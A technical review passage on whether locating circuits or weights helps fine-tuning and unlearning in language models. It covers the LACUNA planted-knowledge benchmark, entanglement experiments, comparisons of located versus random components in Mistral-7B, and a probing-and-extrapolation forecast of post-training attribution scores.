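Testing a localization method requires a correct location to compare its results with. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) sets this location by choosing weights at random before training a model on the facts, so it doesn't depend on any attribution method. If the location came from a trusted attribution method instead, the test would only show how far the two methods agree, and both could share the same bias and be wrong.

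They used a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, with 1,200 invented people, each with an email address, phone number, birth city and driver's licence. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap between groups. Embeddings, normalization layers and the last two transformer blocks were not eligible. Training on text about a person updated only the weights assigned to that person's group, through the same kind of mask as in locate-then-update. Training on ordinary text, mixed in to preserve general abilities, updated all the weights. Masks of 1% or 2% were too small for reliable memorization. Three groups formed the forget set and three the retain set, so the forget mask covered 15% of the eligible weights.

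Boglioni and colleagues then ran four unlearning methods:

- AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME and MEMIT, edits MLP matrices in layers 4 to 8 and tries to leave other facts unchanged. The layers came from earlier work, so this wasn't a new run of causal tracing.
- MemFlex uses gradients to choose modules and trains only those.
- SimNPO lowers the probability of the forgotten answers without localizing anything.
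- OracleGrad receives the true forget mask and trains only those weights, with gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set.

Precision here is the probability that a randomly chosen weight inside the forget mask gets a higher change score than a randomly chosen weight outside it. A value of 0.5 means the changes have no relation to the mask. Boglioni and colleagues tried several change scores, including the size of the change and whether it reversed the original learning, and reported the best result for each method. The table covers email addresses in the smaller model. The two memory columns give the percentage of answer tokens that the model reproduced.

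| Method | Forget set | Retain set | Change on ARC-Easy, a science test | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | 0 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | −6 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | −18 | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | +2 | 0.915 |

Each method's precision hardly varied across the four types of personal detail and the two models. AlphaEdit and MemFlex never exceeded 0.501, and SimNPO stayed between 0.512 and 0.516. OracleGrad's precision is high by design because it can't change anything outside the mask. Its success at forgetting personal details while preserving other knowledge is more useful to know. In the larger model, removing email addresses lowered the MMLU score by 28.8 points with SimNPO and 1.5 points with OracleGrad.

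The precision test puts methods that choose whole layers or modules at a disadvantage. The masks are scattered weight by weight, so every eligible matrix contains about the same share of forget weights, and no layer is a better choice than another. Boglioni and colleagues also measured precision inside the parts that AlphaEdit and MemFlex had edited, and it was no higher. The scores therefore show that the methods didn't find the planted weights, but they are weak evidence about choosing layers in an ordinary model, where a fact might be concentrated at certain depths.

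To measure relearning, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models to answer questions about a separate set of people. They questioned each model 200 times about each of 100 forgotten people, and counted a forgotten detail as leaked if it appeared even once. Many email addresses leaked after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO and fewest after OracleGrad.

They take this as a sign that precise unlearning erases knowledge instead of hiding it. The other details fit that explanation less well. SimNPO, despite its near-chance precision, resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did for phone numbers and driver's licences. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model, with a precision of 0.500. A method evidently doesn't need to change the planted weights in particular to remove knowledge durably, at least against this attack.

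### Shared structure as a rival explanation

LACUNA fixes which weights store the details to be forgotten and puts the retained people's details in different ones, so OracleGrad can't directly overwrite the retained details. OracleGrad's success might depend on this separation as much as on knowing where the forgotten details are. In an ordinary model, the knowledge to remove and the knowledge to keep may share weights, activations and processing steps, which researchers call entanglement.

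Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, varied how entangled biology was with other subjects inside a model. They trained six models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved one attention head and 64 MLP units in each layer for biology. During special training steps, biology articles updated only the reserved parts, and the model processed some of the other articles with those parts switched off. The models differed in how much of their training used these steps, from none to the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of it. On three measures of distance, activations for biology and for unrelated articles were further apart in models with more special training, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%.

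They then unlearned biology with three standard methods, none of which used information about the reserved parts. At the same increase in loss on biology, the most separated models suffered about four times less damage on unrelated text than the most entangled model under two methods, and 1.3 times less under the third. The 1.3-fold difference is uncertain because the error ranges overlap. One of the fourfold differences came from a method that did very little damage to any of the models.

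Knowing the location can't explain these gains, since nobody used it to choose which weights to train. But the study doesn't show that location is irrelevant, because the special training also concentrates biology knowledge in a small part of the network. The better separated models therefore probably store it more locally too, and Wybitul and colleagues say they couldn't change entanglement in isolation. Their result supports shared structure as one cause of collateral damage, and it might help explain why Lee and colleagues gained nothing from knowing the target region. The rest of the model still used those value vectors, so changing them could do as much harm as changing others.

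The study also comes closer to predicting the effects of training than the localization experiments do. Measurements of the models before unlearning roughly predicted which would suffer more damage. This result covers only side effects on text outside the forget set, in six small models with the same architecture and training data.

### Why the unlearning studies disagree

The studies disagree mostly because they measured different outcomes. When Guo and colleagues tested their edits in the format used for training, all the localizations did about equally well, which is close to what Lee and colleagues found for unlearning. The lookup layers did better than the others when the questions became multiple-choice, but Lee and colleagues didn't run such a test.

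The researchers also localized different things, which accounts for some of the remaining difference between the results. Poor localization can't explain the result with planted knowledge, because Lee and colleagues knew the target region exactly. But they scattered the target and random vectors through the whole model, so both sets covered the same range of depths. Guo and colleagues compared layers at different depths, which play different roles in recalling a fact. The choice of which vectors to train within a layer could be unimportant even if it matters whether the trained layers act before or after the model has looked up the fact.

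In the one study that compared them, fact lookup had no clear advantage over random choices in resisting relearning. Boglioni and colleagues report no run that trained an equally large random mask with OracleGrad's objective, so OracleGrad's resistance might come from the objective or from the small number of weights it changed. Lee and colleagues ran the matching random control but not the relearning test. The only benefit of localization that has held up against a matched control is therefore that training the lookup layers makes a change carry over better to another question format, which is a narrower result than lasting removal.

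## Training only the located components, compared with random ones

Most of the unlearning experiments removed facts. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen and colleagues compare training located components with training random ones on skills as well as facts, and they track the circuits throughout fine-tuning. They argue that circuits move too much during training for locations found beforehand to guide it. Their comparison with random components is well designed, but their explanation for the result depends on measurements that lack a baseline.

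### Two tasks trained together

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, two openly available models, using 15 datasets. In most runs the model had to learn a target task while keeping a second ability intact, usually OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The loss was the sum of the losses on the two tasks. Five target tasks recur:

- Arithmetic, such as "What is (2 - 8) - 4?"
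- Bool, which asks whether an expression such as "(True AND True) OR False" is true.
- Gender, which asks for the pronoun that fits a name.
- SST2, which asks whether a phrase is positive or negative.
- Winogrande, which asks which of two things a sentence refers to.

A component in this study is a single weight matrix. Each attention head has four (query, key, value and output), and Chen and colleagues count two in each MLP layer. They found each circuit by edge pruning, which learns a mask that removes as many edges as possible while keeping the model's output nearly the same. They ran it once with noising and once with denoising, then averaged the masks, because each kind of patching misses some components that the other finds. They trained for ten epochs, with twenty observation points in each.

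### Distance, stability and conflict

Circuit distance measures how far the edges' causal effects have changed. The effect I(e) of an edge e is the absolute change in the output logits when a patch replaces what the edge carries. With θ for the weights before training and θ′ for the weights at a later step,

distance = Σₑ |I_θ(e) − I_θ′(e)|

Chen and colleagues take the sum over all edges and scale it by the largest range of effects, so that tasks with bigger logits don't automatically get bigger distances.

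They treat this distance as a measure of migration, meaning that the task moves to other components, but it also rises when the effects of the same components grow. For example, if training changes the effects of three edges from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the distance before scaling is 0.6 and the last edge becomes the most important. If training instead multiplies the three original effects by 1.6, the distance is also 0.6, but the edges keep their order and their shares of the total. Further training on the name task in GPT-2 small, which mostly strengthened the original heads, would also produce a large distance.

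Circuit stability measures how well two circuits agree when they come from the same weights but different examples:

stability = average of ρ(C_s, C_s′)

Here s and s′ are random samples, each containing 20% of the target data. The symbol ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both circuits rank the edges in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Chen and colleagues interpret high stability as a sign that the model has settled on a way to do the task. A large distance with high stability would then mean that a settled mechanism has moved.

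Circuit conflict estimates how far the requirements of two tasks conflict. The method turns each circuit into a list of logical conditions. For example, if forgetting one task requires switching off head A or head B, while another task needs both heads on, no setting meets both conditions. A solver searches for the smallest group of conditions that can't all hold, and the size of that group is the conflict score.

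### Skills, knowledge and tasks already mastered

Chen and colleagues report that attention edges moved further than MLP edges in almost every run. They link this to a common view that attention heads carry skills and MLP layers store knowledge. To test the link, they trained Mistral-7B on two skills and two sets of facts. The skills were Induction, which involves continuing a repeated pattern, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley", and Reverse, which involves reversing a list. The facts came from FEVER and zsRE, which contain factual statements to complete.

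| Task | Share of attention matrices in circuit | Share of MLP matrices in circuit | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP | Stability, attention | Stability, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 75% | 6% | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reverse | 64% | 9% | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| FEVER | 34% | 41% | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| zsRE | 37% | 56% | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The circuits for the two skills do consist mostly of attention matrices. But Chen and colleagues conclude that skills barely move the MLP circuit, although the MLP distances for the skills are nearly twice those for the facts. Both the attention and MLP parts of the model changed less on the factual tasks. Chen and colleagues also describe drastic updates inside the MLP layers on factual tasks, but stability there was 0.94 or more, which counts as settled by their own definition.

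Distance depended more on how well the model could already do a task. Chen and colleagues grouped tasks by starting accuracy, and for three of the tasks they also made a set of 500 questions that the model already answered correctly. The figures below are averages over three tasks in each group.

| Starting accuracy | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP | Stability, attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, on selected questions | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
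| Above 70% | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Below 40% | 1.64 | 0.92 | 0.49 |

This is close to the comparison missing from the arithmetic study by Wang and colleagues, who proposed that fine-tuning strengthens a circuit the model already has and rebuilds one it lacks. Attention circuits changed more on tasks the model was initially worse at, but these tasks also differed in other ways from those it was better at, so starting skill isn't the only possible reason.

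Chen and colleagues emphasize the first row, where the circuit changed even though the model had nothing left to learn. They take this as proof that circuits are dynamic by nature. Accuracy on these questions fell by 3 to 7 percentage points during training, so the runs did change the model. But the attention distance was almost the same at a perfect score as at ordinary mastery. We would expect this if most of the 0.97 came from something other than learning, such as greater confidence in the same answers or disagreement between circuit searches.

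### Why attention might only seem to move more

The distance formula doesn't divide by the number of edges, and attention must have many times more edges than the MLP layers because each head sends its output to later layers separately. Mistral-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each. With four matrices per head and two per MLP layer, it has 4,096 attention matrices and 64 MLP matrices. The sum, 4,160, fits the paper's statement that 3,000 to 3,500 components are nearly 80% of the total.

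If the reported distances are plain sums, the conclusion could reverse. Attention's total on Induction is only twice the MLP total, but there are many more attention edges, so the average MLP edge would have changed far more than the average attention edge. The comparison is fairer if Chen and colleagues averaged within each type, but the formula doesn't show this step. The tables also include an unexplained factor of 10⁻⁵, which wouldn't change the ratio if it applies to both types. A better measure would divide each type's distance by the total effect of its edges before training, because many attention edges do almost nothing and would pull down a simple average.

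The second difficulty is noise in the circuit search. The distance is zero at the start of training because the starting circuit is compared with itself, but two separate searches of the same weights would not give zero. In the Induction runs without a second task, stability was only 0.63 before any training, so two samples of examples ranked the edges quite differently in an unchanged model. After one epoch of free training, stability had dropped to 0.23 and the distance had jumped to 1.25. The distance then stayed between 1.33 and 1.65 for the remaining nine epochs, while accuracy rose from zero to 0.88. This could mean that most of the change came in the first epoch, but roughly constant noise would produce the same jump and plateau.

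Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated circuit searches on 100 resampled datasets in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The circuits differed substantially even though the models' weights never changed. Exact patching scores also varied a lot between inputs, so faster approximations of patching are not the only cause of the variation.

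Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and used each sample to search for a circuit. They compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 80 have an index of 80/120, or 0.67. A more careful scoring method made the circuits more consistent across samples, but they still depended on how the prompts were worded, whichever examples were drawn. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges.

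Neither study used edge pruning on Mistral-7B, so their figures can't be subtracted from the distances in *Navigating by Old Maps*. Chen and colleagues could have measured the baseline noise directly, as the distance between two circuits from the same weights. Calculating stability already requires two such circuits.

One of the paper's tests, which varied the training set for the name task from 500 to 100,000 examples, suggests that sampling noise doesn't fully explain the attention distance. The distance fell only from 1.57 to 1.50. If the choice of examples accounted for most of it, 200 times as much data should have reduced it more. Stability for attention rose from 0.55 to 0.70, but part of that rise may come from how stability was measured, since 20% of the larger set is 20,000 examples and 20% of the smaller one is 100. The remaining distance could come from randomness in learning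 the masks, real change, or both.

### Edges move, but training freezes components

Locate-then-update freezes whole components, whereas circuit distance adds up changes in the edges, or connections, between them. These connections can change while the components stay the same. *Rewired or Gated?*, a 2026 comparison of base and instruction-tuned models, describes the arithmetic circuits studied by Wang and colleagues as "node-stable but edge-shifting". If Mistral's circuits change in the same way, a map of components could remain useful even when the circuit distance is large.

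A different set of edges doesn't always mean a different mechanism either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted circuits from separate groups of inputs and tested each circuit on its own group and on the others. In five models, a circuit's advantage on its own group was only 0.8 to 4.6 percentage points. Running the old circuit inside the fine-tuned model can show whether the old mechanism still works. Prakash and colleagues did this with their 72 heads, but *Navigating by Old Maps* reports no such test.

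*Beyond Static Interpretability*, a follow-up led by the first author of the earlier study, gives better evidence that fine-tuning changes which individual components rank highest. Chen and colleagues ranked Mistral-7B's components before and after full fine-tuning on four tasks and compared the top 50. Between 18% and 24% of them (9 to 12 components) appeared in both lists, so most of the top 50 changed. Random lists drawn from about 4,000 components would share fewer than one on average, so the earlier ranking still partly predicts the later one.

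That is far less overlap than in the entity-tracking study, where 54 of 72 heads recurred. But that study compared whole heads and allowed the later circuit to be more than twice as large, whereas the follow-up compared lists of 50 individual matrices, which omit an old component if it has dropped to sixtieth place. The follow-up doesn't report how many components two rankings of the same unchanged model would share, so its overlap figures also lack a baseline.

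### 800 located components against 800 random ones

None of these problems affects the comparison between different ways of training. For each of the five main tasks, Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B in three ways:

- Free training updated all the weights.
- Located training updated the 800 components in the circuit found before training and froze the others.
- Random training updated 800 randomly chosen components with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices.

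The control must match the mix of component types because one of Mistral's MLP matrices holds more than a hundred times as many weights as a single head's query matrix. A control matched only by number of components could have had far more or far fewer trainable weights.

On arithmetic, training only the located components gave clearly better accuracy and less circuit conflict than unrestricted training, but it had no substantial advantage over training only random components. Most or all of the benefit on arithmetic therefore came from restricting training, whichever components remained trainable. Without the random control, the circuit would have seemed a good guide to which components to train. Restricted training also beat unrestricted training on the other four tasks.

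Chen and colleagues plausibly suggest that restriction helped because training fewer weights makes it easier to optimize two tasks at once. The learning rate may also explain the result. They used 1 × 10⁻⁵ throughout, and a rate that suits updating a fifth of the components may be too high for the whole model. Training the whole model at a lower rate, or stopping earlier, might have closed the gap.

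The paper's description of the arithmetic runs is also inconsistent, and the paper doesn't explain why. The main text says target accuracy never rose above its level before fine-tuning, but in the test of starting accuracy, free training with the same second task raised arithmetic accuracy by 32.6 points from a start below 40%. This inconsistency makes the gap between free and restricted training harder to interpret than the gap between located and random training, where both runs froze the same number of components.

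### Do larger located sets beat random ones?

Chen and colleagues argue that the tie occurs because a set of 800 located components leaves out too many of those that will matter later. A larger set should include more of them and so outperform a random set. They tested nine sizes between 500 and 4,000 on arithmetic and report that this happens at 3,000 to 3,500 components.

| | Located | Random |
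|---|---|---|
| Target accuracy, range over nine sizes | 0.71–0.76 | 0.72–0.75 |
| Target accuracy, average | 0.737 | 0.734 |
| OpenBookQA accuracy, range | 0.24–0.27 | 0.24–0.27 |
| OpenBookQA accuracy, average | 0.253 | 0.250 |

These figures don't support the claim. The located sets' best target accuracy is only 0.01 higher than the random sets', and the best OpenBookQA accuracy is the same for both. Across the nine sizes, target accuracy varies by 0.05 for located sets and 0.03 for random ones, with no steady trend. Picking the best of nine sizes after seeing the results would also favour whichever method varied more.

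Larger sets should make the two methods harder to tell apart. A random set of 800 contains about a fifth of the located components, while a random set of 3,300 contains about four-fifths of them, because it includes that share of all components. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that training this many components is close to full fine-tuning, and call any claim for localization at that size "exceedingly tenuous".

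Each OpenBookQA question has four options, so guessing gives a score of 0.25, and neither method scored appreciably higher at any size. The model therefore had hardly any of the second ability left to protect, so this experiment had little chance of showing that located training protects it better, even if it does.

The results at different sizes also cast doubt on the idea that the benefit comes from training fewer components. Random training reached 0.75 with 800 trainable components and 0.73 with 4,000, which is nearly all of them. If the restriction itself explained why random training beat free training, most of the benefit should have disappeared at 4,000. Free training may also differ in which kinds of weights it changes. It updates every weight, including the embeddings and the gate matrices in Mistral's MLP layers. Neither is on the paper's list of components, so restricted training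 would have left them frozen at every size.

### Does localization work for knowledge but not for skills?

Many papers on unlearning and fact editing report that changing located parameters works much better than changing random ones. To reconcile those reports with their own result, Chen and colleagues propose that MLP circuits move slowly during training. The components located for a factual task would then still be roughly the right ones afterwards, creating an "illusion of effectiveness". On skills that depend on attention, the same method would fail because the circuit moves away from the located components.

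They tested this by making Mistral-7B unlearn two tasks, WMDP-Bio (multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make weapons) and Induction. Forget efficacy is one minus the accuracy on the unlearned task, so higher is better. The model was again meant to retain its ability on OpenBookQA.

| Unlearned task | Training | Forget efficacy | OpenBookQA accuracy | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP |
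|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | free | 0.685 | 0.467 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| WMDP-Bio | random | 0.716 | 0.441 | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| WMDP-Bio | located | 0.736 | 0.457 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Induction | free | 0.873 | 0.324 | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| Induction | random | 0.952 | 0.359 | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Induction | located | 0.955 | 0.367 | 1.56 | 1.11 |

On Induction, training only the located components gave practically the same result as training random ones. On WMDP-Bio, training the located components was ahead by 0.020, and the explanation depends on this small difference being real.

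WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions. If Chen and colleagues used all of them, 0.020 corresponds to about 25 questions. Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.736 × 0.264 / 1273 + 0.716 × 0.284 / 1273) ≈ 0.018

The difference is therefore only about 1.1 standard errors, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.015 to 0.055. Both models presumably answered the same questions, so a paired comparison could be more precise. For example, if 63 questions were forgotten only after training the located components and 38 only after training random ones, the same gap of 25 would be about 2.5 standard errors. Testing this requires the results for each question, which the paper doesn't give.

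This calculation also leaves out variation between training runs. Chen and colleagues used five random seeds and say that the results stayed within a narrow 95% interval, but they don't report its width, and the tables contain only representative runs. Readers could judge whether 0.020 is more than noise if they had the five individual results.

Even if the advantage of 0.020 is real, it is modest. A model guessing among four options has a forget efficacy of 0.75, and both restricted runs were already near that level. Free training forgot the least but kept the highest OpenBookQA score, so located training on WMDP-Bio achieved some of its forgetting by weakening the ability that OpenBookQA tests.

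The appendix contains stronger evidence for the explanation. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison without a second task, training the model to answer the questions correctly. On WMDP-Bio, located training reached an accuracy of 0.95, while neither free nor random training exceeded 0.82. That gap of at least 0.13 is too large to explain by the choice of test questions. On Induction, the final accuracies were 0.88 for free training, 0.92 for random and 0.89 for located.

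The result could still reflect unstable training. In these runs accuracy collapsed to zero, worse than guessing on a four-option test, and then recovered. On Induction, free training scored 0.64, 0.38 and 0.79 in three successive epochs. When accuracy can change that much within a run, one representative run per method can't establish which method is better. The result makes the experiment worth repeating with all the seeds reported.

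Two tasks are also too few to separate knowledge from skills, because WMDP-Bio and Induction also differ in difficulty, prompt length and answer format. Earlier experiments on knowledge found little or no benefit from localization. Lee and colleagues planted facts in known MLP vectors, and unlearning worked no better in those vectors than in random ones. Causal tracing of MLP layers barely helped to predict which layer a fact could be edited in. If the slow movement of MLP circuits were enough to make localization useful, those experiments should have found an advantage.

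### A different result on arithmetic

The follow-up study repeated the comparison in Mistral-7B, and located and random components differed on arithmetic, where they had previously tied. Chen and colleagues tried two versions. One trained only the top-ranked 20% of individual weights. The other gave every matrix a LoRA adapter, with an average rank of 8 and higher ranks for matrices that seemed more important. For the random control, they assigned the same ranks to randomly chosen matrices. The table shows target accuracy in per cent.

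| What the ranking determined | Task | No localization | Random | Located before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which weights to train | logic | 69.3 | 88.3 | 87.5 |
| Which weights to train | language | 94.0 | 95.0 | 95.5 |
| Which weights to train | arithmetic | 15.7 | 43.8 | 55.8 |
| LoRA ranks | logic | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| LoRA ranks | language | 96.3 | 96.9 | 96.3 |
| LoRA ranks | arithmetic | 71.8 | 76.4 | 83.5 |

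On logic and language, the present-state ranking did about as well as a random one. On arithmetic, it did better than the random ranking by 12 points when used to choose which weights to train, and by 7 points when used to set the LoRA ranks. The arithmetic figures combine four test sets of 600 questions each, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

This result is hard to reconcile with the skill-and-knowledge explanation. Arithmetic had one of the largest attention distances in the earlier study, so locating components before training should have been especially unreliable there. The follow-up differs from the earlier study in ways that could matter. It trained each target without a second task, used seven-option multiple-choice questions, and ranked components by attribution patching instead of edge pruning.

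The baseline in the follow-up was weak, however. Full fine-tuning scored 15.7% on arithmetic, and guessing among the seven options would score 14.3%, so the model had learned almost nothing. All the methods used the same learning rate and three epochs of training. With these settings, selecting better weights may only help a model learn sooner, and the advantage over random weights might vanish with longer or better-tuned training.

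In both studies, training a matched random set of components gave much of the benefit usually credited to localization, and often all of it. The stronger claim in *Navigating by Old Maps*, that locating a model's current components is "fundamentally inadequate" for guiding updates, doesn't hold up. Located and random components tied in its arithmetic runs, but that doesn't show that no advantage is possible, and the follow-up found an advantage for located components on the same kind of task.

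### Locating components in the finished model

If training the located components works only about as well as training random ones, there are two possible explanations. The map of components may be out of date, as Chen and colleagues believe. Or the choice of components may hardly matter because many different sets can learn the task, as in the invented four-weight model, where training either branch reaches the target. In that case, even an up-to-date map wouldn't help.

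Chen and colleagues tested this in three steps:

1. Fine-tune all the weights of the original model on the task.
2. Search for the circuit in the fine-tuned model.
3. Return to the original weights, and train only the components in that later circuit.

On arithmetic, this procedure substantially improved accuracy on both the target task and OpenBookQA. This is evidence that the choice of components matters, and it is the paper's most direct support for its claim that maps go out of date. However, the result covers only one task and, like the main comparison, would be more convincing with a range of seeds and random sets.

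Like CircuitLoRA, the procedure can't be used to choose components before training, because its first step is the training run that localization was supposed to guide. A second run might still be worthwhile if it damaged other abilities less than the first.

A perfect forecast of the later circuit would predict, from the original weights and the training data, exactly which components the search would find after free training. Training those components would give the same result as step 3, and an imperfect forecast would normally do worse. The difference between step 3 and present-state localization is therefore the most that forecasting could be expected to gain. The follow-up study tries to capture this gain by estimating the later circuit in advance.

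The bound applies only to methods for predicting this particular circuit. The components that free training uses when all of them can change may not be the best ones to train when the rest are frozen. Edge pruning may also miss some of the components that free training used. So another way of choosing components could in principle beat step 3, even one not designed to predict where free training would change the model.

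## Estimating the later mechanism before training

If fine-tuning moves a task to new components, the useful ranking of components by importance is the one measured after training. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen and colleagues estimate that ranking from the original weights, the training data and one very short training run. The short run shows the direction in which the data moves the weights. The method then calculates how each component's importance would change if the weights kept moving in that direction.

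### From a tiny training run to a forecast

The method can rank whole weight matrices or individual weights, which the paper calls neurons. It has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model for one epoch on 1% of the training data, at 1% of the normal learning rate. This is the probing run. For two-digit arithmetic it uses 100 of the 10,000 training examples.
2. Subtract the old weights from the new ones to get a direction of change, and calculate how sensitive each attribution score is to a change in that direction.
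3. Multiply the change by a factor K and estimate each score at that distance.
4. Do this for ten random values of K, average the results, and rank the components by the average.

Write E(θ) for the score that attribution patching gives a component in a model with weights θ. If the probing run changes the weights to θ′, the change is Δθ = θ′ − θ, and for such a small step

E(θ′) ≈ E(θ) + S(θ) · Δθ

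S(θ) is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights, which lists how fast the score rises as each weight rises. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. This is a first-order approximation, which treats the score as changing at a constant rate during the step.

Full training is a long series of steps, and S changes along the way. Chen and colleagues replace its average over the whole path with the mean of its values at the two ends, which is the trapezoidal rule. The final formula is

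E_later ≈ E(θ) + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

where E_later is the estimated score after full training and K is the assumed length of the whole change, measured in probing runs.

Suppose the invented model, whose output is p·q + r·s, starts with p = q = 1, r = 0 and s = 3, and training should raise its output from 1 to 5. Each branch's score is its contribution to the output, so p·q starts at 1 and r·s at 0. A step at 1% of the earlier learning rate raises p and q by 0.002 each and r by 0.006, and doesn't change s. With K = 100, the change in r is scaled up to 0.6, and the estimate for r·s is 0 + ½(3 + 3) × 0.6 = 1.8.

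| | p·q contributes | r·s contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 0 |
| Estimate, K = 1 | 1.004 | 0.018 |
| Estimate, K = 10 | 1.04 | 0.18 |
| Estimate, K = 100 | 1.44 | 1.80 |
| Estimate, K = 176 | 1.83 | 3.17 |
| After full training | 1.90 | 3.10 |

The estimate correctly ranks r·s first only if K is above about 73. Ablating the original model could not produce this ranking. The estimate also depends on the training target, because a target of −5 would reverse Δθ.

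### Where the approximations could fail

The formula assumes that training follows a straight line, which isn't quite true even in the four-weight model. The gradient on s is zero at first, so the probing step leaves s at 3, but full training raises it to about 3.16. A real run uses different examples at each step, and its path can bend much more.

The trapezoidal rule is exact only if S changes at a steady rate along the line. The formula predicts no change if a score is insensitive to the weights at both ends but very sensitive halfway, as might happen when a head switches from ignoring a token to attending to it fully. Chen and colleagues call their assumption mild because, they argue, S usually rises or falls steadily during tuning and the resulting error barely changes the ranking.

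The trapezoidal rule may be unnecessary. Because S is the gradient of E, adding up S along a straight line gives exactly E(θ + KΔθ) − E(θ). One could instead load the weights θ + KΔθ into the model and run ordinary attribution patching. Chen and colleagues do this for the model after the probing run, where K is 1, but report no comparison at larger values of K.

K also probably does not represent the distance to the trained model. Full training processes 300 times as many examples as the probing run, over three epochs, at 100 times the learning rate. If every step pointed the same way, the total change would be about 30,000 times Δθ. The steps partly cancel, so the true distance is shorter, but the search for good values of K only tried values up to 100. The extrapolated weights are therefore probably much closer to the original model than to the trained one.

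Two results in the appendix suggest that the formula doesn't work quite as its derivation implies. To save time, Chen and colleagues replace a second derivative with the difference between gradients before and after the probing run. This shortcut produced circuits closer to the trained model's than the full calculation did, so evaluating the formula more accurately gave a worse prediction. Also, even for the top-ranked components, the present score E(θ) was at least ten times smaller than the term added to it. The final ranking therefore depends little on localization in the present model and mostly reflects how strongly the initial update from the data would change each score.

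### How much the forecast improved training

Chen and colleagues tested the forecast in the same Mistral-7B experiment that compared random components with those located before training. They used each ranking to choose either which individual weights to train or which matrices got higher LoRA ranks. "Static" means localization in the original model, and "probing" means localization in the model after the probing run. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

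| What the ranking decided | Task | No ranking | Random | Static | Probing | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which weights to train | logic | 69.27 | 88.31 | 87.49 | 92.76 | 98.51 |
| Which weights to train | language | 94.03 | 95.03 | 95.52 | 96.10 | 96.31 |
| Which weights to train | arithmetic | 15.66 | 43.77 | 55.83 | 87.16 | 98.79 |
| LoRA ranks | logic | 99.73 | 99.64 | 99.75 | 99.96 | 100.00 |
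| LoRA ranks | language | 96.33 | 96.86 | 96.33 | 96.21 | 97.55 |
| LoRA ranks | arithmetic | 71.83 | 76.41 | 83.52 | 99.60 | 100.00 |

Most of the gain on arithmetic came from the probing run. When the rankings were used to choose which weights to train, extrapolation beat random choice by 55 points and probing alone beat it by 43. With LoRA, the leads were 23.6 and 23.2 points. Extrapolation mattered more on logic without LoRA, where it added nearly six points to probing's score of 92.76. Static localization did slightly worse than random there. On language, and on logic with LoRA, all the methods scored so well that they were hard to tell apart.

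Extrapolation may matter more on harder problems. Chen and colleagues tested arithmetic problems with two to seven digits and one to six operations, and report that accuracy fell steeply with static and probing localization but held up with extrapolation. They also report that their method stayed ahead on five- and six-step problems in LLaMA-2-13B and Qwen3-30B.

However, these problems are easier than they seem. For "What is 80 plus 29?", the seven options are "#####", "dnfidlg", 378, 54942, 388, 109 and 4, so a rough estimate is enough to pick 109. The seven-digit example includes the option "apple", and only one of its numbers is the right size. The 100% accuracy therefore shows that the model learned to choose a plausible option and name its letter, which may require fewer new components than exact calculation.

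Some of the reported figures also need explaining. In the paper's main comparison, the extrapolation method scores 86.31% on language when it selects weights and 87.55% when it sets LoRA ranks. In the ablation, these scores are 96.31% and 97.55%, both exactly ten points higher. An appendix gives 97.55% for the sentiment task alone, so the ablation might cover one language task instead of the average of five, but that wouldn't explain why both gaps are exactly ten points. The probing run's 87.16% on arithmetic is also identical to the score of a different method, fact-lookup localization, in the main comparison. This could be a coincidence or a copying error, but the LoRA results support the same conclusion about probing without that number.

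Static localization beat the random baseline on arithmetic here but tied with it in *Navigating by Old Maps*. The switch from edge pruning to attribution patching probably doesn't explain the difference, because Chen and colleagues tried both in the earlier study and arithmetic accuracy was nearly the same (0.74 and 0.73, respectively). The second task and the question format are more likely causes, but neither paper varies them separately.

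The main comparison also includes CircuitLoRA, which in its original form needs the circuit found after fine-tuning. It reached 98.60% on arithmetic, almost the same as the two versions of the forecast. This could mean that the forecast is nearly as good as knowing the later circuit, or that the task is too easy to reveal differences between good rankings when the model is trained with LoRA.

### Does the forecast find the right components?

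To test a forecast more directly than by measuring accuracy after training, one can rank the components in the fully fine-tuned model and count how many of the top 50 the forecast had identified. Chen and colleagues did this on four tasks that the trained model performed perfectly. The figures are percentages.

| Task | Static | Probing | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated pattern | 22 | 18 | 28 |
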